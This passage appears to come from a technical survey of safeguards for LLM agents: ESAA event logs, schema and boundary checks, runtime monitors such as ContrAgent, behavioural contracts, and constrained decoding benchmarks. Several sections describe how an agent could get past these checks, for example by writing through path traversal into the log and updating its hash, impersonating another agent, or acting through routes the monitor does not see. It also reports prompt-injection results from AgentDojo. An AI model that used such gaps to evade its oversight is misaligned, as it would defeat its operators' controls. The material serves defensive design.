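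The comparison in step 6 uses a hash, a short value that is computed from data and almost certainly changes if the data does. The published pseudocode rebuilds the task list from the log, writes it in a fixed form with sorted names and no spaces, computes its SHA-256 hash, and compares the result with the hash stored in `roadmap.json`. This detects changes to the log that affect the tasks. It would miss a manual edit to `roadmap.json` that marks a task as done, because the pseudocode never hashes the task list in that file.

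The order of steps 3 and 4 is also risky. A crash between them would leave changed files with no matching write in the log, although dos Santos Filho states that ESAA records events before any irreversible effect. A later implementation, *esaa-core*, closes both gaps, according to its page on the Python Package Index (PyPI). It compares the replayed state with the stored files themselves. It also prepares new files in a temporary location, appends the event to the log, and only then moves the files into position. After an interruption, it can finish any write already in the log.

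The later implementation also deals with the race by locking the log, rereading it, and refusing to append if the log's next sequence number or the hash of its state differs from what the caller expected. This checks the version of the whole project, so an event from an unrelated task can block a sound result. *ESAA-Security* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026), an adaptation for security audits, describes a narrower check. The agent restates what it believes its task's status to be, and the orchestrator rejects the output if that status is out of date.

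### Two projects run with ESAA

Dos Santos Filho reports two case studies. The first produced a landing page, a simple one-page website, through nine sequential tasks and 49 events. Three coding tools, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did the work, and the set-up also simulated the orchestrator's behaviour. The study is therefore better evidence of whether models can keep to the format than of whether an independent program would stop them if they didn't.

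The second project was a clinical dashboard with live audio transcription. It had 50 tasks, and its log recorded 86 events over about 15 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex GPT-5 took ten tasks each, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro took five each. At the time of analysis, 31 tasks were done, 2 were ready to start and 17 were waiting. The paper's abstract lists both projects as ending in success, but for the dashboard this cannot mean that the software was finished. The log contains completion events for only 30 of the 31 finished tasks. The team may have finished the other one before the log began.

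Dos Santos Filho presents the dashboard as evidence that agents can work at the same time under one log. A published extract shows Opus claiming five tasks in five seconds and completing the first task 26 seconds after claiming it. The completion event carries the result `"Rules documented": true`. The log records who claimed each task and when, but the completion event gives a reader no way to check whether the rules were documented well, or at all.

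Both projects recorded zero rejections, but that result alone does not show whether the agents followed the rules or the checks were never tested by an invalid output. Neither study includes a comparison run without ESAA. Dos Santos Filho concludes only that the architecture is technically feasible, and notes that the number of rejections does not measure software quality.

The overhead was low. He estimates 200 to 500 extra tokens (the units of text that models process) per call. Validation and logging took less than a second per event, and the dashboard's log came to about 15 kilobytes, or roughly 175 bytes per event. That is enough for a time, a task and an agent's name but not for the contents of a source file, so replaying the log can restore the list of tasks but not the code. The later implementation stores the contents of each written file separately, with hashes from before and after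 the change.

### Outputs that ESAA's schema accepts

The paper prints the schema for agent outputs in full, so anyone can test it. It has sensible features. It requires eight members, refuses undeclared ones at the top level and fixes the schema version with `const`. But `payload`, the member that holds the agent's actual work, has no required members of its own. An output with the other six members filled in and these two conforms:

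```json
"action": "agent.result",
"payload": {}
```

The agent has reported a result without proposing any change. An `issue.report` with an empty payload also conforms. A schema could prevent the empty issue report by using `oneOf`, as version 2 of the refund schema does, to require an issue in every report of that type. But whether a result needs file changes depends on the task, since a QA task might find nothing to change. A boundary rule therefore has to look up the task and reject a result that lacks the files the task needs. The rule could find those files in the `files` member that ESAA's task list has for each task. The later implementation requires at least a record of the agent's checks before the agent can complete a task.

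The schema's rule for file paths is the pattern `^(\.roadmap/|src/)`, which has a start anchor but no end anchor. It checks only how a path begins, so all of these conform:

```text
src/index.html
src/../../other-project/settings.json
.roadmap/activity.jsonl
```

The first is an ordinary source file. In the second, each `..` moves up one folder, so the path leaves the project. The third is the event log. Agents had a legitimate reason to write in `.roadmap/`, because the landing-page project kept its specifications and QA reports there. The same folder holds the log, the task list with its stored hash, and the contract files that limit what agents may do. If an agent changed the log and updated the stored hash to match, the replay check in step 6 would still pass.

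The boundary rule for paths has to work on the real destination:

```text
target = resolve(project_folder, proposal.path)   # applies ".." and follows links
if target is not inside write_folders[task.type]: reject "boundary"
if target is in protected_files:                  reject "protected file"
```

A stricter pattern could reject `..`, but it could not detect a link inside `src/` that points to another folder, because that depends on what is on the disk. The list of protected files covers the log, the task list and the contracts, in case someone later sets a write folder too broadly.

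The cases above don't prove that ESAA would have written to its own log. Besides the schema, the orchestrator applies boundary rules, which may have caught them all. In the later implementation, specifications go in `docs/spec/` and QA reports in `docs/qa/`, away from the log, and each type of task has its own write boundaries.

Two smaller gaps concern identity. The schema allows `idempotency_key` to be an empty string, so two unrelated results could share a key, and under a rule like rule 3, the second would count as a copy of the first. The orchestrator should refuse empty keys or, better, issue the keys itself. The schema also requires `actor` to begin with "agent" but doesn't stop one agent from giving another agent's name. The orchestrator should check that `actor` matches the agent it called.

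### Conformance and permission

The shop might run a second agent that writes product descriptions. If a supplier's document contains a hidden instruction, that agent could emit a refund object for A-1042 identical to the support agent's. Both objects conform to the schema, but Rule 2 accepts only the support agent's because it takes the role from the session. If the rule relied on a `role` member in the schema instead, the second agent could write "support" there.

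The later version of ESAA mostly follows this principle. Only the agent that claimed a task may complete it, and by default only an agent with a QA or orchestrator role may approve the result. According to its PyPI page, the program looks up the role in a file and, if that fails, infers it from the agent's name, so any name beginning with `agent-qa` counts as QA. This fallback is safe only if the orchestrator assigns the names.

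Permission is harder to track when one agent delegates to another. Song's rule is that delegation can never add privileges:

allowed(sub-agent) ⊆ allowed(parent agent) ∩ authority(original caller)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∩ keeps only what both sets share. If the parent agent may refund any order and send email, while the customer has authority only over her own orders, the sub-agent may do no more than refund her orders. Software outside the model computes this intersection at every handoff. If the parent agent supplied it instead, a hidden instruction that reached the parent could give the sub-agent access to every order.

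## Contracts over a sequence of actions

Suppose the shop limits total refunds to 300,000 cents ($3,000) a day. One day the agent requests ten refunds of 40,000 cents each, on ten different orders. Each request conforms to the schema, whose maximum is 50,000 cents, and passes the four boundary rules. Together the requests come to 400,000 cents. The eighth takes the total past the daily limit, even though it is acceptable on its own.

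The shop also wants the agent to email a confirmation after every refund. On order A-1042 the agent refunds 1,800 cents and stops. The orchestrator has no bad output to reject, because the fault is that the agent never sent the email.

Song describes the same problem in multi-agent systems, where "locally plausible outputs combine into globally invalid behavior". Catching such faults requires a monitor, a program that follows the trace as it grows and checks whether each action is valid given the earlier ones.

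### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor knows only the steps so far. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite point, and no continuation can repair it. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs, then for every run σ:

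σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i] τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run and τ is any continuation. The daily limit is a safety property because once the shop has paid the eighth refund, the day's total is 320,000 cents and no later action can lower it. A monitor that keeps a running total can stop the agent just before that payment.

"A confirmation is eventually sent after each refund" is a liveness property, meaning that any unfinished run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. However many actions the agent has already taken, its next one might be to send the missing confirmation, so a monitor cannot detect a violation until the run ends. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce, in which a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serve a customer who has paid, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

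A deadline makes the requirement a safety property, because a violation can be detected as soon as the deadline passes. Whether the monitor can prevent the violation depends on whether the deadline is measured in time or in actions. If the email is due within ten minutes, the monitor can detect a late one but cannot prevent it, because time passes whatever the monitor blocks. If the email must be the agent's next action, the monitor can block every other action. The agent then cannot break the rule, although it can still stop without sending the email.

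Some policies compare several possible runs. For example, a policy might require that the agent would have made the same refund decision for the same lamp if the customer had a different name. Schneider shows that a monitor watching one run cannot enforce such policies, so a team has to test for compliance by running the agent on both versions of the case.

### Holding actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. Such a monitor can report to the program that an action succeeded while holding it back, then release it once the whole sequence is acceptable. They proved that this enforces some liveness properties, such as a rule that any run that takes an action must eventually perform an audit.

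For the shop, the monitor would hold the refund until the agent had written the confirmation, then release both. If the agent stopped after requesting the refund, neither would take effect. The orchestrator could instead insert the confirmation itself, using a template and the amount it has already checked. This is simpler and doesn't rely on the model to write the confirmation.

Holding an action back fails when the agent needs a real reply to it. If the confirmation must quote the payment provider's reference number, the payment has to go out first. Ligatti and colleagues similarly note that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for a real reply and then undo the sending. A monitor may also be unable to insert an action that requires a secret key it lacks.

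Overlapping cases can also block a monitor that covers the whole shop and must keep actions in their original order. If each new refund arrives before the last one is confirmed, some refund is always unconfirmed, so the monitor never has a complete sequence to release. Ligatti and colleagues found this pattern in programs that open and close several resources. Giving each customer's case its own monitor avoids the problem.

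### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor of this sort that sits between a language-model agent and its tools. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's environment, including tool results, user input, permissions and other agents, with a guarantee about the agent. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

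Both parts are formulas in a temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The formulas combine simple tests, such as whether the agent called a tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls it has made:

```text
refund only after a check:  (not refund until check) or always not refund
at most two transfers:      always (count(transfer) <= 2)
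confirm every refund:       always (refund -> eventually confirm)
```

A language model can help to translate a written policy into formulas, which a person then reviews. Once the contract is in use, no model takes part in the checking. ContrAgent treats each formula as an automaton, a machine with a set of states that moves from one to another as it reads each action. On an unfinished trace, a contract has one of three verdicts:

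- IDLE: the assumption has failed permanently, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- FAIL: the guarantee has failed permanently and the assumption has not.
- ACTIVE: neither has failed permanently.

Take the third formula as the guarantee, with an assumption that is always true:

| Step | Agent's action | Confirmation owed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order A-1042 | No | ACTIVE |
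| 2 | Refund 1,800 cents | Yes | ACTIVE |
| 3 | Add a note to the order | Yes | ACTIVE |
| 4 | Email the confirmation | No | ACTIVE |

The verdict stays ACTIVE throughout, so ACTIVE alone does not mean that the agent has met its obligations. The full trace satisfies the guarantee and ends with the verdict ACTIVE, but a session that ended after step 3 would get FAIL. When a session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unmet obligations.

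The shop could instead require the confirmation to be the agent's next action after a refund, with `always (refund -> next confirm)`. After step 2, ContrAgent would prompt the agent to send the confirmation, and it would reject the note at step 3. `next` counts only the agent's own actions, so the payment provider's reply does not count.

Suppose the team adds an assumption that the email service stays up, and the result of step 3 shows an outage. The verdict becomes IDLE. The agent has not broken its contract, but the customer has a refund and no email. ContrAgent reports failed assumptions separately from failed guarantees, and the shop needs an alert for both.

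ContrAgent checks a proposed call before the tool runs. If the call would break a contract, ContrAgent blocks it by default, but the contract can instead specify redirecting the call to a safe alternative or escalating it to a person. The agent receives the contract's identifier, a short explanation and any required next step, such as checking the refund policy first. ContrAgent also removes the rejected call from the trace, so a blocked refund does not count towards a limit.

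But its counters belong to a single session, and the shop's ten refunds may come from ten sessions. The daily total therefore has to be in the shop's database, and the orchestrator must lock the total while checking and updating it, as it does with an order. Or the shop could divide the day's limit among its agents in advance. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) has a similar rule for resources such as tokens and time, which requires the budgets an agent delegates to stay within its own.

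### How well ContrAgent worked

Xiao and Liu belong to Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent. The main live test used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Each task comes with an operating procedure that either permits or forbids the user's request. The researchers ran 40 tasks per field, three times each, with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

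| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting and the second model mostly prevented forbidden actions, but they also blocked many permitted ones. The gap grew with the number of constraints. On tasks with ten or more constraints, prompting completed 18% of the permitted tasks and ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent completed fewer permitted tasks with this model, 68%, because a monitor does not make the model more capable.

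These figures depend on having the right contracts. Xiao and colleagues also replayed the contracts over recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, and the contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Giving the monitor the true outcome of the main action raised this only to 75.4%. Most of the remaining failures were not covered by any contract.

In AgentDojo, a second benchmark, attackers hide instructions in tool results. The contracts blocked actions whose target came from a tool result and was not legitimate for the task. Across recorded runs of 22 models, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. This probably overstates the contracts' effect, because the researchers took some of the legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solutions, which would not be available in a real deployment. The replay also counted an attack as stopped at the first blocked call, without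 testing what the agent would have tried next. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only changed the agent's written reply.

A third test measured how well ContrAgent detects unsafe behaviour after the fact, using R-Judge's 571 records of agent conversations. ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Its combined score was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o. Another system, which uses a language model with a memory of past cases, scored higher than both.

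The last test used τ²-bench, which grades customer-service agents by the final state of a database. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded runs against 37 rules from the benchmark's written policies. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but it did not also follow every rule all four times on any task. This was because of a minor rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which it broke in nearly every successful run. Without that rule, it succeeded and complied in all four attempts on 19% to 59% of tasks. A more serious violation occurred in the telecom tasks, where in 46% of its successful runs o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage.

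### Agent Behavioral Contracts

A ContrAgent contract gives a definite verdict on each run. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, instead describes how often an agent keeps its contract, and allows it to recover from minor breaches. The contract has six parts, shown here with examples for the refund agent:

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The state before the agent starts | The customer has logged in |
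| Hard invariants | The state at every step | No card number appears in the conversation |
| Soft invariants | The state, with brief lapses allowed | The tone is polite |
| Hard governance constraints | Every action | No refund exceeds $500 |
| Soft governance constraints | Actions, with brief lapses allowed | Replies stay within a token budget |
| Recovery | What to do after a soft violation | Ask the model to rewrite its reply |

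At each step t, the hard score C_hard(t) is the fraction of hard constraints that hold, and C_soft(t) is the same for soft ones. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract over a session of T steps if, given the preconditions, two statements are true:

P[C_hard(t) = 1 for every t] ≥ p

P[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ for some t′ from t to min(t + k, T)] ≥ p

The parameter p is the lowest acceptable probability, δ is the fraction of soft constraints that may be broken at any time, and k is the number of steps allowed for recovery. Suppose there are ten soft constraints, with p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 2. If the agent breaks two at step 5, at least nine of the ten must hold at step 6 or step 7. At least 99% of sessions must pass this test, and at least 99% must have no hard violation.

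Bhardwaj calls the soft guarantee "bounded liveness", but its finite deadline makes it a safety property in Schneider's sense. With δ = 0.1, it also allows the agent to break the same soft constraint at every step of every session. A shop that cares about confirmations should make that constraint hard, for example by requiring that no refund go unconfirmed for more than two actions. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, stress that the soft guarantee concerns recovery and does not cap deviation. They also test and reject the first paper's assumption that agents in a chain fail independently.

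Bhardwaj first ran the enforcement software on 200 synthetic scenarios, and it found every labelled violation. No language model took part, so this shows that the code applies the contracts as written. In the main live test, seven models gave financial advice in six-turn sessions, 30 per model with a contract and 30 without. In the contract sessions, the prompt included the rules, and the model had one chance to rewrite a reply after a soft violation. The software logged hard violations but took no other action on them. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each of 12 constraints held.

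Average hard compliance was 0.973 with contracts and 0.961 without, but soft compliance was lower with contracts, at 0.829 against 0.982. Bhardwaj argues that contracts exposed violations that would otherwise have gone unmeasured. That does not explain the difference, because the same evaluator reportedly applied the same constraints to both groups. Either the contracts made soft compliance worse or something differed in the scoring. The sample is also too small to establish a high p, since even 30 sessions without a hard violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of almost 10%.

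Three further tests used four of the models. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 always recovered from soft violations, while Llama 3.3 70B recovered half the time and Mistral Large 3 recovered 17% of the time. When Bhardwaj inserted hostile or contradictory prompts, average hard compliance under contract stayed at 0.911 or above, but the paper gives no matching figures for agents without contracts.

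The last test removed parts of the contract to see which ones mattered. It measured drift with a score that combines broken constraints with changes in the agent's mix of actions. For each model, average drift was identical to three decimal places in all five conditions, including one with no constraints to break. Bhardwaj describes the sessions as independent, but independent runs of a language model should not agree that closely. The test is therefore weak evidence about what each part contributes.

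### Values that expire or change on the way

An agent can also call the right tools in the right order and still spoil a value it carries from one call to the next. Suppose the payment provider returns a signed refund link that expires after ten minutes. If the agent waits too long, or changes one character when copying the link, the refund fails.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, call such a value an observation contract, because the system that issued it restricts its later use. They write it as (o, t_issue, τ, π), where o is the value, t_issue is the time of issue, τ is how long it stays valid, and π is a test of whether it is intact. A value o′ that the agent submits at time t′ satisfies the contract if:

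t_issue ≤ t′ < t_issue + τ and π(o′) = 1

In the benchmark, π compares SHA-256 hashes, so changing one byte makes the check fail. The 33 tasks imitate real services, with login flows, signed requests and rate limits. Of these tasks, 24 test freshness and integrity together. A simulated clock controls the time. Some tasks also reproduce faults in ordinary software that shorten long inputs or re-encode links, and the agent has to work around these faults. A reference solution passed all ten random variations of every task.

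The researchers ran 38 models three times on each task. The grader read only the log of requests that reached the simulated service, so an agent could not pass by claiming to have followed the rules. The best model in this May 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77 of 99 runs (77.8%). Newer models were not always better, and successive versions in the GPT-5 family scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%. Giving GPT-5.1 the label of its error raised success by only three runs, or 7.1 percentage points, on 42 runs it had failed.

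The shop can avoid the copying problem for the refund link by having the orchestrator store the link, show the model a short name for it, and put the real link into the call. The orchestrator can also check the link's expiry time just before the call and request a new link if necessary.

### Which events the monitor sees

A contract on refunds covers only the actions that the monitor recognises as refunds. If the agent can also issue store credit, change the price of an old order or run a script that calls the payment provider, it can exceed the daily limit while the monitor's total stays at zero. Schneider's example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file, works only if someone has found every way the program can send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. The agent must also be unable to change the monitor's records.

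Events also need correct names. If any call to the email tool counts as `confirm`, a message saying "We are looking into your claim" fulfills the obligation from step 2. A better definition requires the right customer, order number and amount, and a result showing that the mail service accepted the message. ContrAgent can test all of these, but Xiao and colleagues state that its counters rely on the surrounding software to report events accurately. In Bhardwaj's live tests, a language model named the events by judging each reply, so its errors entered the trace.

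Wang and colleagues log requests at the receiving end, where every request arrives regardless of its route. The shop can do the same by comparing the monitor's trace each night with the payment provider's list of refunds. A refund that appears only in the provider's list came through a route the monitor does not cover.

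## Enforcing the schema during generation or after it

The checks described so far all run after the model has proposed something. A team can also intervene earlier, while the model is writing or even while its developers are training it. It has four methods to choose from, and it can combine them:

| Method | How it works | What the orchestrator can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt describes the format | Nothing, since the model may not follow it |
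| Validation | A validator checks the finished output, and the orchestrator rejects failures or asks again | Every accepted output conforms |
| Constrained decoding | Software blocks each token that would break the schema | Every complete output conforms to the rules that the software enforces |
| Training | Developers reward the model for conforming outputs | Fewer failures, but no guarantee |

Prompting alone is rarely enough to make a model's output follow a schema. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) put schemas in the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, and more than a quarter of the attempts failed validation.

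### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called the decoder picks one, either the most probable or one drawn at random. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop, which comes after a preparatory step:

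1. Compile. Before the model starts, software turns the schema into a grammar or an automaton.
2. Find the permitted tokens. A token is permitted if at least one valid output begins with the text so far plus that token.
3. Mask. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. Renormalise. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Pick a token, update the automaton and return to step 2. The token that ends the output is permitted only once the object is complete.

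A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't track unlimited nesting. A pushdown automaton can, because it also has a stack that records which objects are still open. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the stack matters with a token that contains two closing braces. The first brace closes an inner object, and the second is permitted only if the outer object already has all its required members.

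Member order causes a harder problem. JSON objects are unordered, so an exact automaton must track which members the model has already written. Cao and colleagues prove that an object with k required members can need at least 2ᵏ states. That is 32 states for a refund with five members and more than a million for an object with 20. Some decoders avoid this by fixing the order, which blocks outputs that the schema allows.

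### One step with five tokens

Suppose a customer asks for a refund after the return period has ended. The model has written `"action": "` and its whole vocabulary is five tokens. Version 2 of the refund schema permits three of them:

| Token | Model's probability | Permitted? | After masking and renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deny` | 0.35 | No | 0 |
| `refund` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.60 |
| `decline` | 0.15 | Yes | 0.30 |
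| `reject` | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| `escalate` | 0.05 | Yes | 0.10 |

The permitted tokens have a total probability of Z = 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50. Each permitted token v gets the new probability

p′(v) = p(v) / Z

Before masking, the model gave a combined probability of 0.65 to `deny`, `decline` and `reject`, which all turn the claim down, and 0.30 to `refund`. Of those three, the schema permits only `decline`, which had a probability below 0.30, so a decoder that takes the most probable token now writes `refund`. Without the mask, it would have written `deny`, the validator would have rejected the output, and the model could have corrected the word to `decline`.

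The distortion depends on Z. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) credits this result to Reddy and colleagues, who treat masking and renormalising as a projection, the smallest change to the model's distribution that gives blocked tokens no probability. For a single step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this change is −log₂ Z. Here it is 1 bit, and it approaches zero as Z approaches 1. A good prompt therefore still helps constrained decoding. If the prompt lists the three permitted actions, the model is more likely to write `decline` even without the mask, so the mask changes the distribution less.

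A mask can also cause the model to write a wrong value one token at a time, because it checks only that some valid output remains possible. Suppose the shop owes a customer 90,000 cents, the schema's maximum is 50,000, and each digit is one token. The model writes 9, 0, 0, 0, and the decoder permits each digit because 9,000 is a valid amount. It blocks the fourth zero, so the number has to end there, which produces a valid request for $90 instead of $900. Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case, in which a model about to write "89,000" can't use the comma and writes 890000.

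### What the providers guarantee

When OpenAI launched its version of constrained decoding in 2024, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a new model using it scored 100% on OpenAI's own tests of complex schemas, while an older model without it scored less than 40%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't isolate the effect of the constraint because OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better.

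The current guides are more useful because they state the exceptions. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* promises that the model will always follow the supplied schema, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises valid JSON that matches it. Both companies support only part of JSON Schema:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on numbers | `minimum`, `maximum`, `multipleOf` and exclusive bounds | Not enforced |
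| Limits on strings | `pattern` and nine values of `format`; string lengths are not on the list | String lengths not enforced |
| Undeclared members | The schema must forbid them | The schema must forbid them |
| Optional members | Not allowed, but a member may be `null` | Allowed |
| Order of members | As in the schema | Required members first, then optional ones |
| Refusal | A separate `refusal` field | `stop_reason` is `refusal`, and the text may break the schema |
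| Token limit reached | The response is marked incomplete | `stop_reason` is `max_tokens` |

Google Cloud also offers Anthropic's models, and its *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* confirms that limits on numbers and string lengths are missing. Published tests of Google's own Gemini models, described below, show that requesting enforcement does not guarantee a conforming output.

Anthropic's API returns a refusal with the HTTP success code, 200. An orchestrator that checks only the status code will treat the refusal as a normal reply, so it needs to check the stop reason before parsing the output.

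OpenAI returns an error if a schema uses an unsupported feature, and it would not accept version 2 of the refund schema. Version 2 has `oneOf` at the top level, an optional order number and `unevaluatedProperties`. The team can wrap the output in an object with one member, and give that member three alternatives under `anyOf`, which OpenAI supports below the top level. The alternative for an escalation would be:

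```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": { "type": "string" },
    "version": { "type": "integer", "enum": [2] },
    "action": { "type": "string", "enum": ["escalate"] },
    "cause": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["missing_information", "not_permitted", "tool_failure"]
    },
    "order_id": { "type": ["string", "null"], "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{4}$" }
  },
  "required": ["reason", "version", "action", "cause", "order_id"],
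  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The orchestrator then removes the wrapper and any `null` order number and validates the result against version 2. `reason` comes first because OpenAI's models write members in schema order, so the model can explain the case before it chooses an action.

Anthropic's Python and JavaScript SDKs can adapt a schema automatically by moving the unsupported limits into the members' descriptions, where the model can read them but the decoder doesn't enforce them. This weaker guarantee is safer in the $900 case because the model can write 90,000, the validator rejects it, and a person sees the case. A shop using OpenAI can get the same behaviour by leaving `maximum` out of the schema it sends and keeping it in the schema it validates against.

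### How many real schemas a decoder can handle

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from sources such as GitHub, function-calling datasets and the configuration files of the cloud system Kubernetes. They tested six constrained-decoding frameworks and measured the share of schemas for which each produced a conforming output:

| Framework | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
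|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | Accepted under 1% |

The first five rows are results for a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, while the OpenAI and Gemini rows are for those companies' own models, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The figures date from January 2025, and providers have since changed what they support. OpenAI scored low because it refused schemas. It accepted only 9% of the large GitHub schemas, but every output it produced for the accepted ones conformed. The function-call column is the most relevant to agents, and the frameworks differed little in it.

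Besides failing to compile a schema, a framework can over-constrain generation, which blocks valid outputs, or under-constrain it, which lets invalid ones through. Geng and colleagues ran the four open-source frameworks on JSON Schema's official test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories but let invalid outputs through in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 and let invalid outputs through in 1. A framework that accepts nearly every schema may therefore enforce less of each one.

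Cao and colleagues built a newer tool, DConstrain, for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. It still failed to compile 1,072 of 5,754 schemas from the same benchmark, or 18.6%. DConstrain didn't support the schema's features in 789 cases and hit limits on time, memory or size in 274. The other nine failures came from programming errors or were unexplained. The unsupported cases included 178 schemas in which DConstrain could not prove that the branches of a `oneOf` excluded each other.

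Cao and colleagues then gave XGrammar 305 of the schemas that DConstrain had rejected because of `oneOf` or `allOf`. XGrammar accepted 298, but for 124 of these the researchers found JSON text that XGrammar allowed and the schema did not. For example, XGrammar allowed the bare number 0 for a schema that required an object. The figure of 124 out of 305 is not a general error rate because the researchers chose difficult schemas, and their limited search may have missed further cases.

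Speed is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. In tests on five small models, *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and mostly slowed generation by less than 4%, while Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average to compile one. Constraints can also speed up generation. When the schema leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of the next member, Guidance inserts the text without running the model for each token. In Geng and colleagues' tests on function calls, this cut the average time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds.

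### Checking and trying again

A team can avoid the coverage problem by letting the model write freely, validating the result and sending any errors back. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, compared this loop with the providers' own constrained decoding on all 9,558 schemas. They allowed up to five retries:

| Model | Constrained | Unconstrained, first attempt | Unconstrained, after retries |
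|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% in 1.7 s | 86% | 94% in 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% in 1.9 s | 91% | 98% in 3.1 s |

Even without retries, the unconstrained models covered more schemas. The retry loop helped most on GitHub schemas with more than 500 fields, where it raised GPT-5 nano from 9.5% to 92.1%. On function calls, the increase was only from 97.0% to 98.8%. The error messages added 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points on the largest schemas but made little difference on easy ones, where starting again from scratch worked about as well.

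Constrained decoding's limits with keywords such as `minimum` and `minLength` are mostly practical, since exact automata can become very large. Lee and colleagues argue that the limit is theoretical because grammars can't express such rules, but an automaton can enforce a numeric bound digit by digit, and OpenAI's decoder supports `minimum`. Verma also points out that these formalisms can express string lengths.

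Constrained decoding compares more favourably when a team writes its own schema, because the team can use only supported features. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark weights every schema equally, while real use may concentrate on schemas that constrained decoding handles better or worse. The refund agent's schema is small, so its team can choose between the methods by how they affect the answers.

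### The Constraint Tax

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured this effect on small models that can run on a phone or a cheap server. The "tax" is the accuracy a model loses when it has to answer the same questions under a constraint:

Tax = max(0, accuracy without constraint − accuracy with constraint)

Because of the maximum, the tax is zero when a constraint improves accuracy. The main experiment used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and 1,000 artificial problems, such as adding coloured balls or tracking who holds a key. Each model answered every problem in all five output formats, which produced 15,000 outputs. The central comparison is between a prompt that asks for JSON and a decoder that enforces a minimal schema allowing only the answer.

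Validity rose from 61.5% to 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, a program can't use a correct answer inside broken JSON. Counting only outputs that were both correct and usable, which Ray calls executable accuracy, the figures were almost equal:

| Outcome | Prompt only | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
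| Invalid | 38.5% | About 0% |

The constraint turned nearly all the visible failures into outputs that were valid but wrong. Accepted outputs were also less likely to be correct under the constraint, at 11% compared with about 20% (12.0 of every 61.5) with prompting alone.

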